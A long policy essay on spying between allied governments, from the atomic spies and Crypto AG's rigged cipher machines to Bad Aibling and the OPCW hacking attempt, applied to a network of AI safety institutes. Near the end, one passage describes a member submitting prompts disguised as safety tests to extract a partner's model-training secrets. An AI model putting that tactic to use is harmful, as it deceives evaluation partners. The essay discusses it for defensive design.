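May's actions led the United States to end the exchange of atomic information, according to the Nuclear Museum's biography of him. The timing gives this claim some support. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to put the American nuclear programme under civilian control. His first version allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. News of the Canadian spy ring broke in February 1946, while Congress was debating the bill. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators in a closed session that May had passed information to Soviet agents. Legislators then changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The final McMahon Act, which President Truman signed that August, allowed the death penalty for passing on "restricted data". It covered civilian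 as well as military information, and made no exception for the allies who had helped to build the bomb.

But American officials were already withholding what Britain wanted most. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, described the negotiations in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal memorandum probably written for a summit in December 1953. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had promised one another "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and asked for help. According to Arneson, the American negotiators did not want to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also feared that a new agreement would have to go on a public register at the United Nations, which was discussing international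 control of the atom. The talks broke down in the spring of 1946, before the act passed. Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the promise had covered only basic science.

Arneson does not mention spies. He was writing for American colleagues and had no need to spare British feelings, so the omission suggests that espionage was not the main American reason in 1946. He also points out that the Quebec Agreement had a single aim, to finish the bomb as quickly as possible. Much of the American interest in sharing ended with the war.

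Secrecy within the American government did further harm. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war, but he told nobody in his government, and officials could not find the American copy. Congress had not seen the Quebec Agreement either. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that if it had, there would have been no McMahon Act. He may have been flattering a visiting prime minister, but Congress did write the law without knowing what the president had promised.

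The scandal probably hardened an existing refusal. It also came while legislators were writing the rules, and they put the refusal into law. A negotiator can relent when circumstances change, but Congress took eight years to loosen the act and four more to let Britain back in fully.

### Uranium, Fuchs and the frozen talks

Relations between Britain and the United States began to improve because the American programme was running short of uranium. Under a wartime arrangement, Britain received half the ore from the Belgian Congo and had far more than it could use. Attlee had complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, and much less on everything else. In November 1947 the Americans reopened negotiations, chiefly to get more of the ore. Under the agreement of January 1948, known as the modus vivendi, Britain let them have it and gave up its right to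 a say over the use of the bomb, and the two countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas.

Once the Americans had the ore, Britain had less to bargain with. It asked for complete collaboration after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Washington offered to supply American bombs if Britain cut back its own programme, and Britain made a counter-offer. Influential Americans, including two senators on the joint committee, opposed any such deal. The talks stopped when police arrested Fuchs in February 1950. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer" and did not come out in his time.

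Accounts differ on how much else stopped. Brown writes that Fuchs's confession terminated the 1948 arrangement. Arneson, the State Department official responsible for these relations, wrote more than three years after the arrest that the arrangement still governed them and that the exchange in nine areas continued, although the Americans gave less than Britain would have liked. *What's the Context?* (2020), an article on the British government's history blog, supports Arneson, describing the talks as suspended but the fundamentals as unchanged. Most likely the arrest ended negotiations for a better arrangement and left a modest exchange in place. Brown calls the prospect of a joint programme small, so Fuchs may have ended a deal that was already failing.

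More scandals followed before the damage could be repaired. Pontecorvo vanished in the autumn of 1950. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected to Moscow in 1951. He had officially told the Americans that Britain would build its own bomb. When May left prison early, Washington took it as further proof that Britain was soft on communism. The Americans tempered their accusations because they had found Soviet spies in their own ranks, such as David Greenglass, an army sergeant at Los Alamos.

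Military cooperation continued throughout. American bombers had been based in Britain since 1948, and the two countries fought together in Korea. The government's historian judges that the wider relationship, including security and intelligence work, stayed solid.

### How nuclear sharing came back

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952. President Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act unreasonable, and Congress loosened it in 1954. A 1955 agreement allowed some exchange of military information, and in 1956 the two governments agreed to share nuclear submarine engine technology. Members of the joint committee objected, partly because they still doubted, six years after Fuchs's arrest, that Britain met the security standards in the 1955 agreement. Eisenhower withdrew the offer as an election approached. The Suez crisis that autumn, when Britain and France tried to seize the canal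 against American wishes, halted other talks on nuclear strategy for several months.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable. Within days Harold Macmillan, Britain's new prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower to propose pooling their efforts. The next month Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress changed the law again in June 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. They extended it indefinitely in November 2024.

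The Americans came back mainly because the two countries faced a common danger and Britain had proved it could contribute something. Repairing the partnership took almost twelve years from the McMahon Act and more than eight from Fuchs's arrest. Britain spent much of that time and a great deal of money working out what the United States already knew. An AI safety institute that lost access to its partners' results would likewise have to go without them or duplicate the work.

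### Pollard: a short break and a promise

Jonathan Pollard, an American naval analyst arrested in 1985, gave Israel secrets about other countries. He searched American databases for information on the Arab states and handed over satellite photographs and reports on Soviet weapons. Intelligence relations between the United States and Israel broke off for only "a short while", in Golan's words, and Israel promised not to spy in the United States again. But an American court sentenced Pollard to life, successive presidents refused to pardon him, and he reached Israel only in December 2020, after 30 years in prison.

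Pollard said he had acted because American intelligence was withholding information that Israel needed for its security. Thomas Dolce, who admitted in 1988 to giving South Africa documents on the Soviet military, reportedly told the FBI that he was doing what the United States should have done. People caught spying have good reason to explain themselves this way. Still, *Spying on Friends and Foes* (Dictus, 2022) finds several cases in which friendly states stole information about enemies they shared with the United States because no sharing agreement covered it. These cases support the worry that each refusal to share gives an ally a reason to spy.

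Israel's promise changed how it gathered information on the United States more than how much it wanted that information. According to Golan, Israel avoids treating the United States as an intelligence target but still gathers information on it within limits, mostly about politics. The United States also kept collecting intelligence on Israel, and in 2011 it emerged that the FBI had tapped the Israeli embassy's telephones.

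The dispute between the United States and Israel over Pollard's spying ended quickly, for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. The stolen material concerned third countries, so the Americans did not have to fear that Israel now knew their own plans. Both countries also had a lot to lose in the Middle East if the dispute continued. Neither would be true if an institute stole a developer's training methods.

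### Economic spying

Spying on an ally's economy is closer to what AI developers fear. In February 1995 France accused five Americans, including the head of the CIA's Paris station, of spying and told them to leave. They had allegedly bribed officials for information on France's position in world trade talks, its domestic politics, and its telecommunications and broadcasting policies.

The two governments had meant to settle the matter privately. After the story reached *Le Monde*, a State Department spokeswoman complained that France's handling was "inconsistent with the approach that allies have taken to resolve sensitive matters". Dictus describes officials in both countries playing the affair down to protect the friendship, and does not mention either side suspending any cooperation. Seven years later, French and American officers were running a joint counterterrorism centre in Paris.

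French services also spied on American companies, and one company reacted more sharply than either government. Hughes Aircraft, an American defence contractor, pulled out of the 1993 Paris Air Show after its name appeared on a list of targets attributed to French intelligence. This matters for safety institutes because they depend on private developers for access, and companies have less reason than governments to forgive an ally's spying for the sake of a larger relationship.

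It can also be hard to tell which government, if any, is behind a theft. Ronald Hoffman, a manager at an American contractor, sold software for identifying rockets by their exhaust trails to four Japanese companies, including Nissan and Mitsubishi. He earned $750,000 and was convicted in 1992. Dictus treats this as spying by an ally, but the buyers were firms, and nothing in the account shows that the Japanese government directed them. A victim that wanted to preserve good relations could choose to believe that its ally's government was not involved.

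### Merkel's phone and the agreement that never came

In October 2013, Snowden's documents exposed the tapping of Angela Merkel's phone, and German officials went to Washington to ask for a mutual promise not to spy. President Obama announced in January 2014 that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose. He would not sign a no-spy agreement, and said in February that the United States had none with any country.

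That is hard to reconcile with the no-spying understanding that the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, reached with the head of the CIA in 1951. Golan notes that historians disagree about whether anyone signed it. Either way, a government may be more willing to make such a promise privately to one partner than to announce it in front of dozens of others. Ten members of a network would find it even harder to agree on such a promise.

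The German government took its sharpest public step in July 2014, when it asked the CIA's chief in Germany to leave after reports that the Americans had been recruiting German officials. Critics whom Dempsey consulted that month still wanted to protect part of the relationship. Stephen Szabo, for example, called it stupid to recruit agents to spy on a parliamentary committee, but thought cooperation against terrorism was vital. Merkel said that with so many problems, the two countries should concentrate on the important ones. Russia had annexed Crimea that March. In June 2015 German prosecutors closed their investigation of the phone tapping for lack of evidence that would stand up in court.

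The United States gave Germany an apology of sorts and a unilateral assurance with an exception. The alliance survived without the no-spy agreement that advocates of restraint would require before any further sharing. The public record of the affair does not show whether German officials told the Americans less in private afterwards.

### Greenland

In 2021 reporters revealed that Denmark's secret service had helped the NSA spy on Merkel and other European officials. Denmark has since reportedly become a target itself. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American intelligence agencies had orders to learn more about Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom that President Trump wanted to acquire. The orders covered its independence movement and local attitudes to American mining.

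The Danish foreign minister summoned the senior American diplomat in Copenhagen to explain. Five weeks after the report, Denmark's parliament nevertheless approved an agreement, negotiated under the previous American administration, that let American troops use Danish bases. In August, Danish television reported that Americans linked to Trump were trying to influence opinion in Greenland, and Denmark summoned the diplomat again.

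The quarrel began because the United States wanted to own Greenland. It grew much worse in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and other European countries that opposed his plans for the island, then dropped the threat. The reported spying served those plans, so nobody can cleanly separate the harm it did from the harm done by the American claim. In the earlier cases, the target could at least assume that the spying government wanted to keep the alliance as it was.

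### What the statistics add

Dictus made a rare attempt to study spying on allies quantitatively. He digitised the President's Daily Brief, the secret summary that American intelligence agencies prepare for the president each morning, for the years 1961 to 1973. This gave him 48,099 observations, each pairing a news item with a country it concerned. He scored countries 0 if they were communist, 1 if neutral, 2 if allies outside NATO, and 3 if NATO members. Then he used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each item and tested whether the counts changed with the country's score.

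Reports on friendlier countries contained more positive words and also more negative ones. The differences were small in the main test, where items averaged 70 words. Items on NATO allies had about a fifth of a positive word more, and less than half a negative word more, than items on communist states. Four other dictionaries, which measured shares of words instead of counts, gave the same pattern. The differences were larger with the most general of these, where positive words rose from about 13.6 to 16.1 per cent of the text. Items on communist countries dealt mostly with missiles, troops and borders, while those on allies dealt more with economics and domestic politics.

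American presidents read a great deal about their allies. About 12,750 of the observations concerned formal allies, slightly more than concerned communist states. But the brief drew on diplomats and other open contacts as well as spies, so it cannot show how much of this information came from spying. Dictus concludes that alliances change intelligence work, but acknowledges that allies are also easier to visit and talk to, which alone could explain much of the difference. Some of the classification is also odd, since it counts India, a leading non-aligned state, as an American ally.

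His second source is a Pentagon centre's list of 180 people involved in spying against the United States between 1975 and 2008. At least 73 worked for the Soviet Union or Russia, 18 for China and five for Israel. France, Japan and South Korea, all members of the Network, have one case each, and Britain, Canada and Australia have none. Dictus warns that the list probably undercounts friendly states severely, because it includes only cases that became public and both governments gain by hiding the others. The numbers cover who got caught and what presidents read, but they don't measure whether cooperation shrank after an exposure, which is what matters for the Network.

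### The cases side by side

| Case | What was taken, and for whom | How it came out | What stopped, and for how long | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn May, 1946 | Uranium samples and a report, for the Soviet Union | A Soviet cipher clerk defected | Helped to harden a law against sharing; limited exchange resumed in January 1948 | American need for uranium |
| Fuchs, 1950 | Bomb designs and a uranium enrichment process, for the Soviet Union | American codebreaking, then a confession | Talks on full nuclear sharing, for about eight years | Sputnik, and Britain's own hydrogen bomb |
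| Pollard, 1985 | American files on Arab states and Soviet weapons, for Israel | American investigators arrested him | Intelligence relations, for "a short while" | An Israeli promise not to spy in the United States |
| American agents in France, 1995 | Trade positions and political information, for the United States | A leak to *Le Monde* | Five Americans had to leave; no public suspension of cooperation | Both governments played the affair down |
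| Merkel's phone, 2013–14 | A leader's communications, for the United States | Snowden's documents | The CIA's chief in Germany had to leave; no public suspension of cooperation | An American assurance, and common problems such as Ukraine |
| Greenland, 2025 | Reportedly, information on independence and mining, for the United States | A newspaper report | Formal protests; an agreement on military bases went ahead | Little to restore, but the dispute over the island grew |

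No alliance in the table collapsed, which supports the case for tolerating spying. But in the atomic cases, which involved a joint technical project, cooperation was interrupted for years. In the other cases, the cooperation that continued, such as work against terrorism, did not require giving the offender more of what it had stolen. A theft from a safety institute would look more like the atomic cases, because the partners would have to decide whether to keep sharing the material that had leaked.

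The table also has a bias that is hard to correct. Governments that settle a case in private probably do so because they value the relationship, and such cases may end with less damage than the public ones. That would make exposure look more harmful than spying usually is. Every case involves the United States, a partner most allies cannot do without, so the table doesn't show what Japan would do if it caught France, or how Kenya would respond to a theft by Britain. The Network also lacks the military bases and common enemies that gave these allies a reason to make up.

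An alliance can also survive with damage that is hard to see. Arneson's nine areas of exchange stayed open on paper while the Americans gave less than Britain wanted, and the text of the agreement would not have shown this. An institute that had caught a partner spying could likewise send less useful results without announcing a grievance, since the Network leaves each member to judge what to share.

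With the right records, researchers could measure whether partners share less after spying is exposed. *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation* (Bock, 2012) compared Britain's wartime intelligence exchanges with the Soviet Union and with the United States, tracking how often the two sides met when they had the chance and how detailed the information they exchanged was. Bock did not study the effects of spying between allies, but the same measures, applied to the months before and after a discovery, would show whether a partner had started to hold back. The Network would need to log which results each member sent, when, and in how much detail. Members could start the log before any scandal, while they still have no reason to hide how much they share.

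## When shared tools and inspection bodies were used for spying

Most of the spying described so far took place outside the allies' joint work, as when Americans tapped Merkel's phone. But if Network members shared testing software, or one day set up a joint laboratory, one member could use it to spy on the others. Intelligence services have done this with cipher machines, a joint listening station and a United Nations inspection team. Russian officers also tried to get into an inspection body's network from a car parked outside.

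### The cipher machines of Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, sold machines that governments used to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. From June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. They had bought it from its founder, Boris Hagelin, for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $7 million, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history based partly on internal CIA and BND accounts that journalists obtained. Customers thought they were dealing with a neutral Swiss firm.

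An electronic cipher machine uses a secret key to produce a long stream of ones and zeros, which it combines with the message. The message is safe if the stream looks random to everyone who lacks the key. Peter Jenks, a mathematician at the NSA, worked out how to produce a stream that looked random but that the NSA could still break. The agency designed algorithms on this principle. Staff of a cover firm, Intercom Associates, posed as consultants and passed the algorithms to Crypto AG or to Motorola, which developed some of Crypto AG's machines. The BND could also influence designs through an advisory board supplied by Siemens. Most of Crypto AG's engineers did not know who owned the company. They built the algorithms into the machines, and customers chose their own keys and felt secure while the Americans and Germans intercepted and decrypted their messages.

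Under the original arrangement, all NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines from Crypto AG. Over time its owners took more countries off the secure list, including Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey. The NSA wanted to sell breakable machines to everybody, while the BND objected to selling them to allies. By 1977 the NSA could read about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted. Without Crypto AG, it would have read an estimated 29 per cent or less.

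Italy and Egypt found a weakness in one Crypto AG cipher machine in 1976, and the Argentine navy found one in another in 1979. Each time, the customers trusted the company to fix the fault, and it supplied a replacement algorithm that the NSA could still break, though with more effort. The Argentines complained again after the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain had read their messages. The company's chief mathematician, who was in on the secret, persuaded them that only their voice scramblers had failed, and they went on buying.

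The company's engineers also endangered the scheme. Jürg Spörndli discovered that anyone who knew just 100 characters of a message could break the best-selling range of machines. Mengia Caflisch broke the corrected version soon after she joined, then started designing algorithms that the NSA could not break. The owners responded by hiring a respected Swedish mathematics professor who knew the secret and could talk his colleagues out of their improvements. The full story came out only in February 2020.

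Switzerland got secure machines, and not only because it was on the list. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found that Crypto AG had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities. Officials could check and even influence the designs because the company developed its products in Switzerland and the government had its own cryptologists. Another supplier did sell insecure devices to the federal administration.

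The Swiss also knew about the weak machines that went abroad. From autumn 1993, their foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign services owned the company. It did not warn the customers. It collected technical details so that it could break the machines too, and later got this knowledge with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions. A Network member that found a hidden flaw in a shared testing tool might also be tempted to keep quiet and use it.

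### How the codebreakers protected themselves from one another

The BND told some of its European partners how the weakened machines worked. In *Maximator* (2020), Jacobs, a Dutch professor of computer security, revealed that five countries had been cooperating in secret since the 1970s. Denmark started the group in 1976 with Sweden and West Germany, the Netherlands joined in 1978, and France followed in 1985. Its members named it Maximator after the Bavarian beer they were drinking. Jacobs relied mainly on unnamed Dutch intelligence sources and a few documents, so his account is better on the Dutch role than on the rest.

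The partners divided up the interception of satellite and radio traffic, and they exchanged the enciphered messages and the algorithms. In principle they did not exchange their methods or software for breaking the ciphers. Each country decrypted for itself, a common practice among such agencies because it stops a partner from feeding a country fabricated intelligence. They discussed codebreaking only in pairs, and each pair communicated in its own cipher system. According to a BND document, the partners learned how the machines worked but not that the BND and the CIA owned the company.

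A partner in a spying operation may not know what its own government has done. Turkey, a NATO member, had a secure Philips machine called the Aroflex for messages to its allies, and wanted new equipment for its internal traffic. The United States and West Germany could not agree on whether Crypto AG should sell Turkey a weakened model. The Americans then went to the Dutch authority responsible for secure communications, which got Philips to build a weakened Aroflex for Turkey. The authority hid this from the Dutch codebreakers for several years. When unfamiliar enciphered messages started coming out of Turkey, the codebreakers' Maximator partners questioned them critically, but they did not know the cause either.

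This matters for the Network because its members meet through their institutes. An institute could sincerely assure its partners that a tool it had supplied was clean, even though another agency of its government had tampered with it.

Maximator turned away countries that it thought lacked the necessary skills, and it never invited Belgium. The Belgians bought weakened Crypto AG machines and voluntarily replaced the secure Aroflex with a weakened commercial version for their diplomatic messages, which both Maximator and the Five Eyes could then read. Belgium had some of the world's best academic cryptographers, but that did not protect its government. The Network's members also differ in capability, and one with a small institute would have to take more of its partners' software on trust.

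### The search terms for Bad Aibling

In 2004 the United States handed its satellite listening station at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, to the BND. In return the BND shared what the station collected. The NSA supplied selectors, which are phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers whose traffic an agency wants to collect. BND staff fetched them from an NSA server, ran them through a filter, loaded those that passed into the collection system, and sent back the results. A 2002 memorandum barred the partners from targeting Germans and allowed European targets only on a few specific topics.

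By 2013 the NSA had supplied the BND with about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet selectors, according to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015), an analysis of the official inquiry. The second number is inflated because one email address can have up to 20 variants, each for a different encoding. Still, staff could not check so many by hand, and in 2008 the BND introduced a three-stage automatic filter. One stage blocked anything obviously German, such as addresses ending in ".de" or phone numbers with the German country code. Another blocked foreign addresses that the BND happened to know Germans were using. The last blocked a short list of items that it would have been against German interests to collect, but the filter was not set to look for French or Austrian ministries.

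The BND had an early warning at the end of 2005, when its staff found 74 phone selectors belonging to the European aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter. They blocked the selectors the next month, and the cooperation continued. In August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures, an employee searched the database for European government agencies and found between 10,000 and 12,000 email selectors from 18 EU countries. That November the BND's president ordered the removal of all email addresses with European endings.

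The affair became public in April 2015. Members of the German parliament asked to see the selectors and the government refused, so both sides agreed that a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, would read the lists and report without naming individual targets. Graulich examined 39,082 selectors that the BND had rejected between 2005 and March 2015. Counting variants of the same identifier once, 62 per cent belonged to government agencies of EU states. Most of these had been active before the BND blocked them, 87 per cent of them for more than 100 days. Graulich judged this a severe violation of the memorandum. About 250 selectors connected with Germans had also been active for a time.

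These figures count what the NSA asked for and probably overstate what it got, because the station listened mainly to satellite links from regions such as Afghanistan, the Middle East and Africa. It would intercept a European official's message only if the message crossed one of those links. But Graulich saw only the selectors that the BND had caught, not the millions that had passed through.

The BND had trouble judging the requests partly because it could not see the reasons for them. The NSA attached a description to each internet selector, but only NSA staff could read it. The BND stopped using the NSA's internet selectors in May 2015 because they came without justifications, which in principle it could have asked for eleven years earlier.

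Germany was also in a poor position to complain. When the BND searched its own target database in November 2013, it found about 2,800 selectors belonging to friendly nations. It deleted them and kept the discovery secret for almost two years. The BND's targets had included the British embassy in India and the French embassy in Mali. After the disclosures, the government promised stricter guidelines for working with the NSA but did not end the cooperation.

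### The inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraqi security units moved the evidence ahead of the inspectors, so the inspectors decided to listen to the units' radios. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a former American marine and a leading inspector, went to Israel and persuaded its intelligence service, the Mossad, to provide scanners. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks, and the British helped decipher the recordings.

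By the end of 1997 Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, feared that the Iraqis would search a member of the team and find the equipment. The taps also produced more material than the inspectors could handle. In 1998 the United States took over the work. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that from then on only staff with American security clearances could take part. The person operating the equipment had to be a foreigner, but Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share clearances with the United States, so a qualified operator was easy to find.

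The Arms Control Association, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the Americans gave Butler and his American deputy the parts of the intercepts about banned weapons and kept the rest. The rest could be valuable because the units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. American officials blamed Iraq for giving the same people both jobs. UNSCOM had started the eavesdropping for its own purposes, but within about two years the United States controlled the equipment, chose the staff and decided who received the results. Butler could not tell whether the Americans were withholding something he needed.

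In a separate operation unconnected with UNSCOM's work, American technicians who installed and ran some of UNSCOM's equipment hid antennas in it, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts this from a March 1999 *Washington Post* report. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly. A government spokesman told CBS News that nobody had used intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM to try to overthrow the Iraqi regime, which is a narrower claim than a denial of spying.

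It is hard to say how much damage the spying did. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed it, and reports of the spying appeared in the following weeks. By then Iraq had already stopped cooperating, and Security Council members were criticizing Butler. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of being spies, and the reports made it harder to argue for sending the same body back. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

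UNSCOM had borrowed many of its experts from governments, which went on paying them. The new commission, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN employees. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give nothing in return.

### A car outside the chemical weapons watchdog

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that its member states, including Russia, keep their promise not to make or use chemical weapons. In April 2018 it was analysing the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. It was also about to investigate a reported chemical attack on the town of Douma by Russia's ally Syria.

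According to the Dutch defence ministry, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, landed in Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports. They hired a car and on 13 April parked it at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. They had an antenna under a coat in the boot, pointed at the building, and equipment for intercepting logins to its wireless network. With a captured username and password, they could have entered the network as if they were staff. Dutch officers stopped them, kept the equipment and put them on a plane to Moscow the same day. The Dutch government announced the operation that October, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, described the visit as a routine trip.

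Unlike the Americans in Iraq, these officers worked from outside the organisation, even though Russia already had a seat on its executive council and received its reports. The risky operation in a car park suggests that Russia could not get everything it wanted through its membership, although it may only have wanted the findings sooner. Carnegie and Carson note that the OPCW's founding treaty requires it to take every precaution to protect confidential information. The attempt is weak evidence that those precautions worked.

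The organisation relied on Dutch military intelligence, with British help, to catch the officers. A safety institute would likewise depend on its host country's security services to stop an attack from the street. But those services' closeness to the institutes also gives other members reason to worry. A joint institute in one member's capital would have to accept that member's protection and the access that came with it.

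### The nuclear agency's vault

Carnegie and Carson tested their case for confidentiality systems on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries to stop Pakistan, but they withheld it because publishing intelligence tends to reveal how a government got it. Carnegie and Carson write that an organisation can ease this disclosure dilemma if it serves as "a kind of bank vault" for shared intelligence.

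The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1997 model agreement gave inspectors wider access in countries that adopted it. It also required the agency to have rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that bind staff to protect it, and procedures for dealing with breaches and alleged breaches.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tested whether better protection made a difference, using new data on the intelligence that governments had disclosed to the agency and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency strengthened its ability to protect intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

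This is the best available evidence for a shared vault, but it does not come from an experiment. The agency tightened its procedures in the 1990s, after inspectors in Iraq found a secret weapons programme that it had missed. The Cold War had just ended, so the United States had less reason to fear that Soviet officials at the agency would see what it handed over. Governments were also more alarmed about hidden programmes. Either of these changes could have increased sharing even if the agency protected secrets no better than before, and statistical methods can only partly separate the effects of changes that happened at the same time.

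The second outcome is harder to interpret because the number of suspected facilities can fall either when states stop building them or when states hide them better. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases could determine the result. AI also has no equivalent of a hidden enrichment plant that a satellite can photograph, and the Network has no power to punish what a vault might reveal.

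Even with a vault, governments still choose which suspects the agency hears about. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) sees risks in intelligence sharing for both the intelligence agencies and the inspection bodies, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements. Secrecy about methods can also cause trouble. In *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012), an analyst of nuclear policy complained that specialists had spent a decade changing how the agency's inspection system worked without explaining the changes to the member states.

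### When members say the agency leaked

Iran has accused the IAEA of letting secrets reach Iran's enemies. In September 2012, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told the agency's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. The accusation resurfaced in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists. Iranian media published documents that they said showed the agency had passed scientists' names to Israel. Within weeks, Iran passed a law suspending its cooperation with the agency.

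A few days before the attack, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the agency had established that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents some years earlier, and he called this bad. Iran also claimed that the agency's reports had given Israel a pretext for the attack. Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

Iran's evidence would not settle who was responsible even if the documents were real. They could have come from a disloyal inspector, a theft from the agency's computers, or a member state that received them legitimately and passed them on. Grossi's complaint about Iran also shows that agency papers can get out without an inspector's help. An unproven accusation can still do harm, since Iran used this one to justify ending inspections. An organisation that keeps good records of who opened which file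 at least has some evidence to respond with.

### Code, copies, staff and logs

The simplest protection is to let every member inspect the code of a shared tool. Crypto AG's owners were able to spy on customers because the customers received only a sealed machine and a manual. Britain's safety institute published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in May 2024, so any member can look for hidden functions. The Network's cyber exercise in 2025 also used public hacking problems and open models. But members chose to do this, and the Network does not seem to have published a rule requiring shared tools to be open.

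Open code helps only the members who examine it. The Swiss were safe because they had specialists, while Argentina remained exposed because it let the seller repair the fault. Members could take turns reviewing each tool, with no member reviewing or repairing its own. They would also need to agree to report any flaw they find to all the others, since the Swiss example suggests that a government may prefer to exploit it.

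Maximator's practice of working on separate copies would suit the Network well. Each institute would run a shared test on its own machines and compare results with the others, so no member would have to trust a score it could not reproduce or let a partner into its systems. The joint exercises already worked roughly like this. But this approach is possible only with open models. To test closed models jointly, members would have to either trust whoever holds the access or use technical methods to hide data during the test.

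Staff rules matter most if members ever set up a joint institute. The Network has no inspectors of its own. Its members lend each other staff, as Britain and the United States agreed to do in 2024. Its public documents appear to contain no common rules on vetting these people, who pays them or what they may report home. UNSCOM used borrowed experts for years before UNMOVIC stopped the practice. A joint institute could employ its own staff from the start and forbid making any one country's security clearance a condition for a job, because the Americans used such a condition to keep control of the eavesdropping in Iraq.

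A shared testing platform would also need a way to handle suspicious requests, the equivalent of the selectors at Bad Aibling. A member could submit prompts that looked like a safety test but were meant to reveal how a partner's company had trained its model. The BND's experience suggests that each request should come with a reason the host can read, and that the host should accept no more requests than its staff can examine. The host would also need to check for threats to others, which a filter designed only to protect the host would miss.

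Logs are useful only if someone independent can read them. The list of more than 10,000 government addresses that a BND employee found in 2013 had disappeared by the time Graulich investigated. Germany's data protection commissioner found that the BND had illegally restricted her inspection of Bad Aibling, according to *Secret report German Federal Intelligence Service BND violates laws by the dozen*. The British institute noticed unusual transfers leaving its systems in July 2026, so at least one member watches its traffic. The Network's public documents do not describe a common log or name anyone who could inspect one.

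## How allies gained and lost access to American models in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Britain's safety institute tested one of the strongest hacking models while European agencies were still waiting for it. In September Anthropic launched a newer version without giving it to the British first, and the White House asked two companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain did. American officials said they wanted to secure their own systems first. By December the institute was again reporting on models it had received before release. No public account of the dispute gives British spying as a reason, so it shows that an ally can lose access without having done anything wrong, but not how partners react to a theft.

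### Britain goes first

On 13 April AISI, the British institute, published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model around which Anthropic had formed an industry group called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Two weeks later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. She told reporters that Britain would cooperate on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

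The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing a Mythos model only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released a newer one that ENISA did not have. ENISA does not represent the EU in the Network, but its wait shows how far one member's access can lag behind another's.

The American institute, CAISI, was also signing agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes how CAISI expanded its agreements in May under a new director, Chris Fall. His predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days.

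### The June order and the pause in CAISI's reports

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June put intelligence and security agencies at the centre of American AI testing. He gave the NSA, the Treasury and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government these models up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose some of those partners.

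*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) rules out mandatory licensing of new models. It does not mention allied governments or their institutes, so it was unclear outside Washington whether British testers counted as trusted partners.

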